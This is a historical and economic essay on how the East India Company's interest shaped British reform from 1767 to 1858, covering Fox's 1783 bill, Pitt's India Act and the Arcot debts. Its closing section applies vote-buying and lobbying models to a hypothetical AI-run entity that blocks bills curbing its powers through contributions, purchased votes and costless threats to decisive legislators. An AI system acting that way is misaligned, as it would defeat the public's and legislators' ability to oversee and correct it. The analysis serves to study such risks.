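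Fox's losses are evidence of pressure, because twelve members changed sides within weeks on a bill that threatened the Company, even though the ministry was still in office and had favours to give. Equal numbers of returned servants and London merchants defected, so neither group was markedly more loyal to the Company. But more than two-thirds of Fox's East India supporters stayed with him, so Philips doubted the statement in the *Cambridge History of India* that all the Indian interest had bitterly opposed the bills.

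These members could not have stopped the bill in any case. Fox's majority on 1 December was 114. Even if all 29 of his remaining East India supporters had voted that day and had switched to the opposition, his majority would have fallen by 58, to 56, and the bill would still have gone forward. The Company's friends in the Commons could embarrass the ministry, but the bill had to be defeated elsewhere.

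### The canvass and the king's message

Three men canvassed the Lords in the first week of December. John Robinson, North's former election manager, had deserted him for Pitt. Atkinson acted for Pitt and Dundas. Charles Jenkinson acted for the king and had a family tie to India through his marriage to a daughter of "Nabob" William Watts.

Atkinson connected this political group to the Company. He had made a fortune supplying rum to the army and had managed the ministry's supporters among the Proprietors before changing sides. He chaired the Proprietors' committee against the bill and had the full support of the City interest. He was also the London agent of Paul Benfield, the Nawab of Arcot's most notorious creditor. This brought him into contact with the Arcot interest, the creditors and agents who wanted the Nawab's disputed debts recognised and paid. In December he joined forces with Laurence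 Sulivan, then aged 70, who led six of the Directors and supported Hastings. North had tried and failed to win Sulivan over that summer.

Robinson concluded from the canvass that the Lords would reject the bill if the king clearly showed his disapproval. He also told Pitt that he could then obtain a majority in the Commons. On 3 December Atkinson wrote to Robinson that everything was ready for the blow, provided that a certain person, meaning the king, had the courage to strike it.

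George III had wanted to be rid of the coalition from the start. Fox had promised a friend the Order of the Bath without asking the king, who had recently refused to grant it. The king was taking advice from Earl Temple, a former Lord Lieutenant of Ireland. On 6 November Temple sent a friend a long survey of the coming session, predicting that the opposition would attack ministers over taxes, the national debt and foreign affairs. He did not mention the government of India. The king's friends were therefore looking for an opportunity before they knew what Fox would propose.

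On 1 December, Lord Thurlow, a former Lord Chancellor, gave the king a memorandum on behalf of himself and Temple. They described the bill as "a plan to take more than half the royal power" and set out ways to stop it. The king could refuse his assent after both Houses had passed it, which no monarch had done to a bill since 1708, but they called this a "violent means". He could dismiss his ministers at once, but this would look almost as violent so soon after a large vote in the Commons. It would be easier to have the Lords discredit the bill first. Too few of them might act unless they knew the king's wishes, so he had to make them unmistakably clear.

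The memorandum shows that the king had received advice on how to defeat the bill ten days before Temple's audience with him on 11 December. Newspapers and members had also been arguing about the bill for three weeks, so the usual story that Temple alerted the king to it at the audience is very hard to believe. The audience probably settled the wording of the king's message. Temple came away with a card authorising him to say that the king would treat anyone who voted for the bill as an enemy, and to use stronger words if he thought they were needed.

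The most important parts of these dealings are poorly documented. Somebody was opening Temple's post, and some of his letters never arrived, so he preferred to meet people and tear up his notes afterwards. No surviving letter shows the king acting because the Company had asked him to. The canvassers, above all Atkinson, connected the king and the Company.

### The Lords and the dismissal

Fox carried the bill up to the Lords on 9 December with a crowd of members behind him. The House of Lords Journal lists seventeen peers and bishops present on 11 December and more than 130 on 15 December.

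The vote that day was only on an opposition motion to adjourn the hearing until the next day, which would give the Company's lawyers more time. Ministers objected, but after a long debate the opposition won by 87 to 79. Two days later the Lords refused by 95 to 76 to send the bill to a committee, and then rejected it.

The two sides' votes on 17 December add up to 171, but the attendance list has only 134 names, so at least 37 votes were proxies, which absent peers had entrusted to colleagues. Several peers withdrew proxies from ministers after the king's message became known. Others depended on the king for the Court offices they held or the promotions they hoped for. He did not need to move many, since the bill would have gone to committee if ten of the 95 votes against it had gone the other way.

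*A full and accurate account of the debates on the East-India Bill* (1784) includes lists of the divisions in the House of Lords, so contemporaries could see who had voted on each side. The lists don't show whether a peer voted against the bill to obey the king or because he already disliked it. The canvass is better evidence of the king's influence, because Robinson and his colleagues expected to win only if the king intervened.

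On 17 December the Commons voted by 153 to 80 for a motion, recorded in *A full and complete account of the debates*, that it was a high crime and misdemeanour to report the king's opinion in order to influence members' votes. The king still dismissed Fox and North at midnight on 18 December, ordering them to return their seals of office through their under-secretaries because he did not want to see them. The Lords' attendance list names Viscount Stormont as Lord President of the Council on the 18th and Earl Gower on the 19th. Pitt became prime minister, and Temple held office for three days before resigning.

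### The election of 1784

Pitt governed for three months without a majority in the Commons. In January he discussed his own India bill with the Directors and Proprietors before introducing it, and told the House that he was acting "by consent and not by violence". The Commons rejected the bill by 222 to 214. Sulivan wrote to Hastings in February that the Company's survival "rests upon a Pitt or a Fox being Minister". Fox's majority shrank steadily, and on 25 March Pitt had Parliament dissolved.

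Robinson had already estimated the result seat by seat. Philips found Robinson's second set of estimates mostly correct where voting lists survive to check them. Robinson advised Pitt that some 72 seats were available "for money" if Pitt could find candidates. Atkinson drew up a list of approved men, some of whom were ready to pay. East India members won 20 of these seats, and at least 14 of them supported Pitt.

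Philips's figures for the whole group show the change since the previous autumn.

| Group | For Fox, November 1783 | Against him | Deserted him over the bill | For Pitt, 1784 | For Fox, 1784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian interest | 20 of 31 | 7 | 6 | 17 of 32 | 7 |
| City and Shipping interest | 21 of 27 | 6 | 6 | 19 of 28 | 7 |
| Both | 41 of 58 | 13 | 12 | 36 of 60 | 14 |

The sixty East India members include four who entered the House in June and July. Twenty-two East India members of the old House did not stand again or lost, and ten of them were Foxites. Fifteen of Pitt's 36 supporters were sitting for the first time, compared with two of Fox's 14.

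The East India members leaned towards the ministry of the day on both occasions, as they later did under Liverpool, and slightly more towards Fox in November 1783 than towards Pitt in 1784. The table is therefore weak evidence that the Company took revenge on Fox. The twelve deserters are better evidence of feeling about the bill, because they left Fox while he was still a minister.

East India members took more than a quarter of the seats on Robinson's list, although they made up about a tenth of the House, so their wealth clearly helped them. But they were mostly buying seats for themselves, and Pitt's managers matched buyers to boroughs. Atkinson narrowly lost a contest in the City of London, where thousands of men could vote. He then entered Parliament for New Romney because Pitt asked the patron, Sir Edward Dering, to accept him, and Dering agreed despite disliking Atkinson's character.

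The opposition spread the idea that East India men had put Pitt in office. Burke told the Commons that Pitt had received support, through Atkinson, from the Nawab of Arcot's creditors. Philips later counted fourteen members of the Arcot interest who won seats between April and July, eleven of them as Pitt's supporters. John Scott, Hastings's agent, insisted at the time that no East India man had returned two members. Philips found only one possible exception in Robinson's papers, which list Richard Barwell for two seats. Pitt's majority in the new House was well over a hundred. He would still have had a majority, though an uncomfortably small one, if all 36 of his East India supporters had been Foxites.

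Pitt had less success in the Company's own election that April. Philips reports that Robinson was disappointed, counting three new Directors for Pitt and three for Fox. In his later book, Philips treated two of the three Directors Robinson had counted for Fox, Hugh Inglis and John Motteux, as firm friends of Sulivan, and concluded that every candidate nominated by Fox had lost. On this account, the men who had helped to defeat Fox were following Sulivan rather than Pitt. When Sulivan stood for the chair, Pitt forbade Atkinson to support him, and Sulivan lost by one vote.

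### Who defeated the bill?

Wilkinson argues that the actual cause of the defeat was the king's resentment of his ministers and the pressure he applied through Temple. He adds that secret dealings with Pitt beforehand allowed the king to dismiss the coalition at once. The canvass strongly supports this account, since its organisers thought the king's disapproval was decisive, and the margin in the Lords was small enough for a few dozen dependent peers to account for it.

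The Company could not have defeated the bill alone. It had more friends in the Commons than in the Lords, and it still lost heavily in the Commons. Its chairman and half of its friends in the House supported the bill. Nobody has produced evidence that it paid peers for their votes, as it had paid for help with its charter in the 1690s. Its lawyers spoke after the canvass, so their arguments probably decided few votes.

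The king had disliked the coalition since April, but he waited for an issue that would make dismissing ministers with a large majority look defensible, and for a successor willing to take office. Fox supplied the issue by proposing to take over a chartered company and naming his friends to run it. The Company then turned a dispute about royal power into one about property, which mattered to every corporation in the country. Pitt also needed to believe that he could win an election, and the seats Robinson expected to get for money helped convince him.

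An alliance between the king and the Company explains these events better than the actions of either alone. The king removed the Company's enemy, and the Company gave the king's action a respectable public justification and gave Pitt some of his candidates. Neither controlled the other. Pitt refused to let Atkinson and the City merchant Francis Baring put Sulivan at the head of the Company, and rejected their plan for ministers to nominate the chairman. The Company kept its patronage under Pitt's India Act of August 1784, partly, Philips thought, because Pitt did not want to offend the 36 members who had helped to make his majority. *British Politics, Imperial Ideology, and East India Company Reform, 1773-1784* (Gilding, 2019) calls the Company a central but destabilising force in domestic constitutional crises. This description fits 1783 well, because the dispute over India became one over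 whether the king or the Commons chose the government.

The king contributed more to the bill's defeat than the Company did. Robinson's canvass implies that the bill would have passed without the king's intervention. Without the Company's campaign, the king could probably still have defeated the bill, because he would have had the argument about patronage and the peers who depended on him, but dismissing the ministry would have been riskier.

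Carpenter and Moss set three conditions for a charge of capture, and the episode meets the one about intent most clearly. The Company meant to stop the bill, as its petitions and the Proprietors' minutes show. Policy also shifted, since the elected House had passed the bill by a majority of over a hundred and the Act that replaced it was gentler to the Company. It is harder to establish whether the shift was away from the public interest. The committees' reports give a definite standard, by which India needed a stronger government than the Directors and Proprietors could provide. A critic can reply that giving the patronage to Fox's friends would have harmed the public in a different way, and the names Fox announced on 3 December make that reply hard to dismiss.

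The weakest part of the charge is the claim that the Company's campaign caused the bill's defeat. The campaign may have emboldened the king and softened the later settlement, but the men who counted votes in the Lords for Pitt did not expect it to win them the vote.

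## Reform from 1767 to 1858 and what delayed it

Parliament first inquired into the Company's affairs in 1767 and ended its rule in India in 1858. The ninety-one years between exaggerate what the East India interest achieved, because Parliament took away the Company's powers at different times. The state gained formal supervision of Indian government by 1784, and Parliament ended the trading monopoly in two stages, in 1813 and 1833. The Directors controlled civil appointments until 1853. The table below leaves out the bills that failed in 1783 and January 1784.

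| Year | What ministers or members proposed | What passed | What the East India interest obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1767 | A state claim on the revenues of Bengal | An agreement for £400,000 a year | The Company kept the territory and the rest of its revenue |
| 1773 | Lord North argued that the Crown would govern better than the Directors | The Regulating Act: a governor-general with a council of four, and a ban on presents from Indians; a separate Act gave a loan | Continued political control and trade |
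| 1784 | Crown control of civil and military government | Pitt's India Act: the Board of Control | Patronage, trade and the right to nominate governors |
| 1793 | Renewal of the charter | Twenty more years of monopoly, with some cargo space for private traders | A dividend of 10½ per cent, up from 8 |
| 1813 | An end to the monopoly of trade with India | Open trade with India; royal approval for the highest appointments | The China trade, administration and patronage for twenty years |
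| 1833 | An end to all the Company's trade, fewer Directors, and competition for civil posts | An end to the trade, and a limited form of competition | Administration for twenty years, all twenty-four Directors and a guaranteed dividend |
| 1853 | A review of the whole system | Open competition for civil posts; eighteen Directors, six of them chosen by the Crown | Administration with no fixed term |
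| 1858 | Crown rule, after the Indian rebellion of 1857 | A secretary of state with a council of fifteen | Seven of the first council seats, which the Directors filled |

The charters explain much of the spacing between reforms. Each renewal from 1793 to 1833 lasted twenty years, and to act sooner, a minister would have had to break Parliament's bargain with the Company. Fox had already been hurt by that accusation. Members also lost interest between renewals. Philips found that even the poorly attended annual debate on the Indian budget stopped after 1807.

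In 1773 ministers had an unusually good opportunity to reform the Company. It was in financial crisis and needed a loan, and parliamentary committees had condemned its conduct. North told the Commons that the Directors were incapable of governing the Company's territory, but he left them in charge of it. UK Parliament describes the settlement as a lease, in which the Company recognised the state's ultimate authority and paid to keep political control. It puts the payment at £40,000 every two years, which is hard to reconcile with the £400,000 a year agreed in 1767. The stockholders opposed the Regulating Act and lost, so their resistance does not explain why North left the Directors in charge.

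### Pitt's India Act

Pitt gave the Directors his first plan on 5 January 1784, when he had no majority in the Commons. Under this plan, the Crown would appoint the governors and commanders-in-chief in India, and a Secretary of State would see all political correspondence. Other patronage was "to be left where it is". After the Commons rejected this bill and Pitt won the spring election, Dundas almost certainly drafted a new one. The Directors received the draft in June, and a copy survives with their objections and his answers.

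The draft allowed the new Board of Control to "superintend, direct and control" civil and military government. The Directors wanted the word "direct" removed because it seemed to let the Board originate measures. They also objected to a clause letting the Board write its own orders if the Directors were slow to submit a despatch. They said it left unclear who could begin business and who would answer for it. Dundas marked both objections "Inadmissible". He gave way only on secret orders about war and peace, which the Directors asked to see and transmit themselves. The final text gave this task to a Secret Committee of three Directors, whom ministers could manage more easily than all twenty-four.

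The Act set up a Board of six privy councillors, including a Secretary of State and the Chancellor of the Exchequer. The Proprietors could no longer overturn a decision that the Board and the Directors agreed on. The Directors could appeal against the Board to the Privy Council, but all six members of the Board belonged to it. In return, the Directors kept the Company's trade and its patronage. They could also nominate the governors and commanders-in-chief, subject to the king's approval, and either the Directors or the Crown could recall the men appointed. Philip Francis complained in the Commons that every principle in the bill came with an exception that defeated it.

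Philips noticed that the Company got better terms in July than in January, although Pitt was much stronger by then. He attributed this to Pitt's wish not to offend his 36 East India supporters and to the failure to win control of the Court of Directors that April. Gratitude to the 36 does not explain Pitt's promise to leave the patronage alone, because he made it in January, before he owed them anything. He made it because the outcry against Fox's bill had shown him the danger of touching the patronage. Philips's explanation is plausible for the Directors' share in the highest appointments, which improved between January and July. But it rests on Pitt's likely motives, since Philips cites no statement by Pitt that he was rewarding these members.

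The concession also lost most of its value within a year. In February 1785 Dundas warned the Company's chairmen that if they sent their own nominee to govern Madras, the Board would recall him. The Directors chose Dundas's friend Sir Archibald Campbell. Philips judged that from then on ministers controlled the highest posts completely. Later that year the Board originated a despatch on the Company's debts, though the Act gave it no right to do so, and the Directors merely approved it. The East India interest had obtained lasting control over junior posts but much less control over policy.

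### The Nawab of Arcot's debts

The Nawab of Arcot ruled the Carnatic, the country around Madras, under the Company's protection. For years he had borrowed at very high interest, chiefly from the Company's servants, and pledged his land revenue as security. By 1784 no one could tell how much his creditors had really lent him. George Smith, a Madras merchant, testified that in 1777 the newer debt stood at six million pagodas, the local gold coin. He did not believe the creditors had lent this much, because it exceeded the value of all the money and goods in the settlement.

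Pitt's Act required the Directors to investigate the debts and provide for those that proved just. The Directors had asked ministers to drop this clause in June, arguing that an inquiry was useless while the Nawab admitted every claim. By September they had changed their minds and drafted a despatch telling the Madras government to examine the debts and pay only the lawful ones.

On 8 October the Board rewrote the despatch to accept every claim without inquiry and to set aside £480,000 a year from the Carnatic revenues for twenty years to pay them. The Directors agreed to pay two older or smaller loans but still wanted an inquiry into the largest, the Consolidated Loan of 1777, in which Paul Benfield had a major share. Even the creditors' agents had admitted that they could not claim the same help for all of this loan as for the other two. Dundas replied that the loan's origin was "obscure",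 but that it was inexpedient to keep the subject alive and that the Nawab had recognised all his debts. The despatch went to India as the Board wanted.

When Fox moved for the papers on 28 February 1785, Burke accused ministers of paying an election debt with Indian revenue (*Mr. Burke's Speech, on the Motion Made for Papers*). He said that Benfield had put eight members, himself included, into the previous Parliament, and that Benfield's agent, Richard Atkinson, had then managed the 1784 election for Pitt from "a sort of public office or counting-house". In return, Burke argued, the Board had exempted Benfield's claims from inquiry. He put Benfield's share at £400,000, which four years' interest at 12 per cent raised to £592,000. At 6 per cent, that sum would yield £35,520 a year.

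Burke accused ministers of allying with the creditors for political support, which he thought did more public harm than direct bribery. He did not claim that the ministers had pocketed any of the money. He conceded that his proof was circumstantial, but argued that secret collusion left no other kind.

According to Burke, Dundas told the Commons that the inquiry was a delicate matter and that exposure would injure the state. He also scorned the suggestion that he had been corruptly influenced, and hinted that the people who defended the Nawab's victims were themselves in somebody's pay. Burke answered that the correspondence was already in print. Dundas had given the Directors a stronger defence, that any settlement was better for Madras than years of further argument. That does not explain why the Board could not pay the two accepted loans while the Directors examined the third. The House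 refused the request for the papers by 164 votes to 69.

Philips found private papers that strengthen the case for a bargain. Dundas had shown the draft India bill to John Call, one of the creditors' agents and an MP who supported Pitt. The Board then sorted the debts into the three classes that Call had suggested to Pitt on 20 April, before the Act passed. Lord Cornwallis, who later governed Bengal, told Dundas that he had consented to these "fraudulent and infamous claims" only "because you could not help it". In 1802 Dundas himself wrote of debts that ministers had been obliged to confirm. Philips concluded that Dundas had promised a settlement in return for election support.

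The voting record gives Burke less support. Philips counted about fourteen Arcot creditors in the Commons in November 1783, eleven of them supporters of Fox. After the 1784 election, eleven creditors supported Pitt. This shift could reflect a bargain with Pitt, but it would also fit men who backed whichever ministry could pay them. Their votes did not decide the 1785 division either. Even if all eleven voted with ministers, ministers would still have won by more than seventy had those eleven voted the other way. Call's access to Dundas before and after the election is therefore better evidence of influence than the number of creditors in the House.

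The Directors, whom critics usually placed at the centre of the East India interest, supported an inquiry. Their motives were mixed, since Laurence Sulivan wanted to embarrass Dundas and Atkinson, but the ministers' new Board, not the Directors, overrode the statute. The Arcot interest captured mainly an executive decision, which a large ministerial majority then protected from scrutiny. The people of the Carnatic bore the cost. The Board's plan had paid off the debts by 1804, but by then creditors were claiming nearly £30 million more from the Nawab. An investigation found about one-twentieth of the new claims valid.

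### Ignorance, patronage, revenue and war

Members' ignorance of India explains Parliament's inaction before 1772 better than capture does. That explanation weakened as parliamentary committees produced more reports, and Bowen finds much evidence that men in key executive positions tried to educate themselves. But ordinary members remained ill-informed long afterwards. In 1833 Charles Grant, the President of the Board of Control, apologised to the Commons for raising such a remote and unpopular subject.

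Members' ignorance of how India was governed also helped to preserve the Company after it had lost most of its independence. Thomas Babington Macaulay, who took over the 1833 bill when Grant fell ill, told the House that India needed a body independent of the government, and that the Company was one. Philips points out that the Board could by then almost always get its way, but members did not know this. Twenty years later they still disagreed about whether the Board or the Directors governed India.

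Macaulay's argument worked because members feared what ministers would do with Indian posts. Pitt had kept twenty-four Directors in 1784, against the advice of some followers, arguing that so large a body was harder to influence and would spread its patronage widely. Fear of ministerial patronage is probably the best single explanation for Parliament's reluctance to take appointments from the Directors, but it doesn't explain why the Company kept its trade.

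Money is a better explanation for the delay. The Treasury acquired a direct interest in the Company's revenues in 1767, but after the crises of 1772 and 1783 the Company looked a poor source of income. In 1786 and 1789 it needed Parliament's permission to raise £800,000 and then £1 million in new capital. The Company's trade mattered later because it subsidised the government of India. A Commons committee found that between 1814 and 1829 the Company's commercial side had supplied its territorial side with almost £5 million more than it received in return. Any minister who closed the business would have had to find that money elsewhere or spend less in India.

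Philips observes that the war with revolutionary France drew attention away from India after 1793, and it may well have discouraged ministers from reopening the settlement. But Parliament opened the Indian trade in 1813, while Britain was still fighting Napoleon. War in India later encouraged reform, since the rebellion was the immediate occasion for ending Company rule in 1858.

Given these causes, capture can explain less of the delay than the length of the record suggests. The Directors and their friends in the Commons were strongest between 1802 and 1806, but no charter came up for renewal then, so their strength cannot have delayed a charter bill. According to Philips, the Directors used that strength to impose their foreign policy on the governments in India.

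### How the Company lost its monopoly

Seats in the Commons do not seem to have protected the Company's monopoly. The Company had 60 members there in 1784, when it kept all its trade, and probably more in 1813, when Parliament opened the trade with India. Philips gives no total for 1813, but there were still 69 in 1818–20 after years of gradual decline, so the number was probably higher in 1813.

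Rival merchants are the most likely reason. Traders in the outports (ports other than London) wanted to send their own ships east, and they too had members in Parliament. *A balancing Act?*, a chapter on the background to the 1832 Reform Act, notes that voters in Bristol and Liverpool regularly returned commercial men by the end of the eighteenth century. It cites a count by Gerrit Judd in which members connected with commerce rose from one in nine before 1761 to one in four by 1832. That quarter was about 165 of the House's 658 members. Some belonged to the East India interest, and the others did not all want the same thing, but many represented businesses with no reason to defend a London monopoly.

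The Company was also vulnerable to public criticism. In 1811 the public learned that its finances were desperate, largely because of debt schemes that ministers had pressed on it. By 1833 campaigners from the outports had spread the belief that the Directors were borrowing from Indian revenues to prop up a failing trade. Philips shows that the trade was in fact subsidising the Indian revenues, but the false claim helped the rivals' campaign succeed.

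Some of the Company's rivals had influence inside it. Private merchants who traded with India worked through London firms called agency houses, which gained considerable influence over the election of Directors, particularly between 1824 and 1830. A writer of the time credited one of these firms with placing most of the Directors in their seats. Directors who owed their seats to private traders were unlikely to unite to defend a monopoly, and the Directors were generally effective against ministers only when united.

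The Reform Act of 1832, which removed many small boroughs and gave seats to large towns, came too late to affect the charter of 1813 but may have affected that of 1833. Nabobs had bought seats in small boroughs, and *A balancing Act?* records that Sir Robert Inglis, defending the old system in March 1831, listed the East Indies among the interests it represented. But most of the decline in East India members came before the Act. Their number fell by 41 between 1806 and 1830, and by 17 more over the elections of 1830 to 1834. The Act may have mattered more by bringing in members hostile to the Company than by removing its friends.

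The stockholders had less reason to resist in 1833 than Philips's word for these years, "surrender", might suggest. Ministers guaranteed their dividend at its existing rate and charged it to the revenues of India, so Indian taxpayers now paid for a dividend that had previously come from the China trade. The Proprietors asked for a guarantee fund of £3 million instead of the £2 million ministers had offered, and otherwise accepted most of the terms. The shipowners and merchants who lived by the Company's commerce had no such protection, so the settlement divided investors from these traders, who had once been the most cohesive part of the interest.

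### The posts the Directors kept

Patronage could obstruct reform without a vote in Parliament. In 1785 Sulivan proposed to replace the Directors' twelve committees with three, staffed according to members' qualifications. Dundas recommended the plan, but the Company's two chairmen blocked it because it would have shared appointments equally, while the existing rules gave senior Directors the best ones.

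The same power could influence ministers. Grant began the negotiations of 1833 harshly, threatening to propose a government of India without the Company if it refused his terms. In May he suddenly dropped two of his demands, for fewer Directors and for a royal veto over their right to recall officials. Philips thinks the most likely reason was personal. Grant hoped to become Governor-General and wanted his brother Robert to have Bombay, while Macaulay wanted a new seat on the council in Bengal, and all three needed the Directors' co-operation. Grant also began addressing the chairmen as "My dear Sirs" instead of "Dear Sirs". His brother and Macaulay got their posts, but Grant did not. Philips's inference is reasonable, although Macaulay also said openly that working with the Directors had improved his opinion of them.

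Competitive examination is the clearest case of a reform that the Directors delayed. In the debates of 1833 Charles Wynn, a former President of the Board, proposed opening appointments to public competition, and other members supported him. This answered the old fear about patronage, because ministers would not choose the winners. Macaulay's compromise was for the Directors to nominate four candidates for each vacancy and for an examination to select among them. The Company needed about 40 new civil servants a year, so the Directors would have had to find 160 nominees annually, and the Board could fill any nominations they missed.

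Parliament passed the scheme, but it never took effect. The Directors argued, with some truth, that Haileybury, the college where the Company trained its civil servants, was too poor to carry it out. Lord Ellenborough, Grant's successor, thought the plan clumsy and left it unused. In 1837 his successor, Sir John Hobhouse, obtained an Act that made the examination optional, then told the Directors he would not impose it. Philips says the Directors had "cleverly and quietly cheated Parliament" with the Board's connivance. They kept their patronage until 1853.

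The Directors' friends in the Commons were at their weakest when this happened, down to about 45. But the Directors didn't need a majority, because the Act was already law and they only had to persuade successive ministers to leave it alone.

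## Models of how an interest buys policy, applied to AI-run entities

The Directors kept their patronage after 1833 by dealing with a few ministers, and the surviving letters show only part of what each side gained. Since the 1960s economists and political scientists have built formal models of such deals. These models show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, so a reader can ask whether those assumptions would hold if the buyer were an AI-run entity, though the models can't prove that anyone bought a law.

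### Concentrated gains and diffuse losses

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones. In an invented example, a bill would give a thousand people 0.01 each, or 10 in all, and a campaign for it would cost 0.5. The group would gain twenty times what it spent, but no member would spend 0.5 to gain 0.01, and all would benefit whether or not they contributed. A firm that stood to lose 6 from the bill could pay for the opposing campaign by itself. The argument assumes that people weigh only their own costs and gains, and that nothing else, such as compulsion or a private benefit of membership, makes them join.

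George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Industries want subsidies and barriers against new competitors, and they can supply the votes and money that political parties need. Most voters have too little at stake in any one regulation to study it. Stigler therefore expected industries to usually obtain regulation and shape it to their benefit.

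The Company's history partly fits this reasoning. The merchants of the outports did more to end its monopoly than the British buyers of Eastern goods, who were numerous and scattered. The merchants were fewer and each had more to gain, so they were a concentrated interest, as the Company was.

An AI-run entity could act even more easily than a merchants' lobby, because one decision-maker would hold the whole stake and would not need to recruit anyone. Olson's argument therefore suggests that it would take part in politics if it had much to lose. How much policy its money could buy depends on the politicians, whom Olson did not model.

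### The price of blocking a bill

Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, which became a journal article in 1994, modelled trade policy as a kind of auction. Each organised interest group tells the government how much it will contribute under each possible policy. The government then chooses the policy that gives it the highest value of G, where

G = C + aW

C is the total of all contributions the government receives. W is the welfare of all voters, measured in money. The weight a is how much the government values a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. If a is 0.5, the government would give up two dollars of public welfare for one dollar of contributions. If a is very large, contributions hardly affect policy.

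*Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman 1997) gives a general theory of how several payers try to influence one decision-maker, such as a government. In equilibrium, each payer gives the least that will keep the government from choosing something else, which leaves the government as well off as it would be if that payer offered nothing.

In a hypothetical example, a bill to take powers back from an AI-run entity would raise public welfare by 10 and cost the entity 6. The government's weight on public welfare, a, is 0.5, so if nobody contributes, passing the bill is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the government. The entity can therefore block the bill by contributing just over 5, and it does so because it would lose 6 if the bill passed. The public forgoes a benefit of 10, and the entity is better off by slightly less than 1 than if the bill had passed.

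Now suppose that a rival firm offers the government 2 to pass the bill. The government already valued the bill at 5, so passing it is now worth 7. The entity would pay at most 6 to stop it, so the bill passes. The rival could have offered just over 1 and got the same result. The government cares no more about the public than it did before, and the bill passes because a firm wanted it too.

Without a rival, the entity can block a bill whenever its own loss is greater than *a* times the public's gain. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 6, it succeeds if *a* is below 0.6. Estimates of *a* for American trade policy are far higher. In an empirical study also titled *Protection for Sale*, Goldberg and Maggi (1999) compared the model's predictions with US non-tariff barriers to manufactured imports in 1983. They estimated that the government gave public welfare a weight of about 0.98 and contributions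 about 0.02, which makes *a* about 49, with a margin of error from about 32 to 99. The working-paper version had put the ratio between 50 and 88. At 49, the entity would have to pay 490 to block the bill and avoid a loss of 6.

This estimate is weaker evidence than it looks that the American government is not for sale. The data recorded how much of each industry's imports faced a barrier, but the model concerns tariff levels. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) also found, in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, that the standard test can give a false positive. They simulated a simpler world in which organised industries received protection whenever imports surged, and the usual method still produced estimates that fitted the auction model. Even if 49 is right for trade in 1983, politicians may give public welfare a different weight on technical questions that few voters follow.

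### Buying votes against a rival

Grossman and Helpman treat the government as one decision-maker, but a legislature has many members, and a buyer needs only enough of them to win a vote. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, showed that paying for only a bare majority is usually a mistake when two buyers move in turn and the losing side always gets a last chance to buy votes away from the winner's majority.

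A second invented example shows why. A legislature has nine members, and none of them cares about the bill, so either side can buy any vote cheaply unless the other side has already paid for it. The bill's backers move first, and the entity, which would spend up to 6 to defeat the bill, moves second. If the backers pay only five legislators, the entity can win by buying back a single vote, so the backers must pay each of the five at least 6. If the backers pay more legislators, the entity has to buy back more votes, so the backers can pay each legislator less.

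| Legislators the backers pay | Votes the entity must buy back | Payment to each | Total cost to the backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 30 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 9 | 5 | 1.2 | 10.8 |

Paying every legislator costs about a third as much as paying a bare majority, but the total of 10.8 is still more than the bill is worth to the whole public and nearly twice what the entity would spend to defeat it. The party that moves last has a large advantage in this example because it can see where the other side is weak. The advantage shrinks if legislators already favour the bill, since the entity then has to overcome their views as well as the payments.

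Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed that Groseclose and Snyder had misstated the condition under which a bare majority is cheapest. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, admitted the error and corrected it by adding an assumption about the winning coalition. Their reason for buying extra votes in other cases still holds.

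The king had something like the last move in December 1783. Fox's large majority in the Commons did not protect his bill once the king's message reached the Lords. An AI-run entity might get the last move more often than a human lobby if it could follow every amendment and respond within minutes. But the legislature's timetable limits this advantage, since nobody can respond after the vote.

### Offers that cost nothing

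When there is only one buyer, a majority may cost less than a single official. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows that an outsider can control a committee at no cost if he can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. An early draft (Dal Bó 2000) gives the example of a property developer who wants three neighbours to sell their shared green space on terms that would hurt them all. The developer promises each neighbour slightly more than the neighbour would lose, but only if that neighbour votes yes and the vote decides the outcome.

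If the other two neighbours vote the same way, each neighbour's own vote changes nothing, so he loses nothing by voting yes. If the other two split, his vote decides the matter, and the payment more than covers his loss. Voting yes is never worse for him and sometimes better, so all three vote yes. Because the vote is unanimous, no single vote was decisive, and the developer doesn't have to pay anyone.

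The same trick would work on the bill in the first illustration, which would be cheaper to defeat if several people decided it. The entity had to pay a single decision-maker just over 5. Suppose instead that three legislators share the government's interest in passing the bill, so that each would lose 1⅔ if it failed. If the entity paid legislators for their own votes, it would need only two, at a cost of about 3⅓. If it could pay for decisive votes only, it would spend nothing.

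Dal Bó first assumes that the buyer knows how much each voter would lose, can make payment depend on how everyone votes, and can make credible promises. He then relaxes these strong assumptions. If the buyer can pay only for a person's own vote, or only for the overall result, he has to compensate a bare majority in full. A secret ballot has a similar effect, because the buyer can't tell whose vote was decisive. A buyer with limited funds may not have to pay anyone, as long as everybody knows he could afford to compensate one majority. A buyer with a reputation for wealth can therefore spend less than one who seems poor.

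The scheme fails if the decision must be unanimous, because every yes vote is then decisive. Binding agreements among the voters also weaken it, and party discipline might act as such an agreement. A legislator who expects constituents to punish him for the vote itself would want payment even if his vote decided nothing. Uncertainty also raises the cost. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2023) models a buyer who does not know how much each member dislikes the proposal and wants to be sure of winning. When members vote simultaneously, the buyer must bribe at least 50 per cent more members than the number of votes needed, or at least 90 members for 60 votes. The more the members' views vary, the more bribes the buyer needs.

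An explicit offer of this kind would be a bribe, but a threat can have the same structure. An entity could let legislators know that it will spend heavily against any of them who casts the deciding vote for a bill. If the threat worked, the entity would spend nothing, and neither the votes nor the spending records would show any pressure. Dal Bó noted that complicated offers may be hard to communicate quickly and safely. AI systems could make this easier, and could estimate each legislator's position from his record, but they would not make the promises credible. Dal Bó's buyer keeps his word to protect his reputation because he expects to deal with later legislatures, and a new entity that could dissolve next month would have no such reputation to protect.

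### Lobbying as free labour

Both vote-buying models assume that the buyer tries to change votes, but American lobbyists mostly talk to legislators who already agree with them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued that this makes sense if lobbying is a subsidy to allies, in the form of labour and information.

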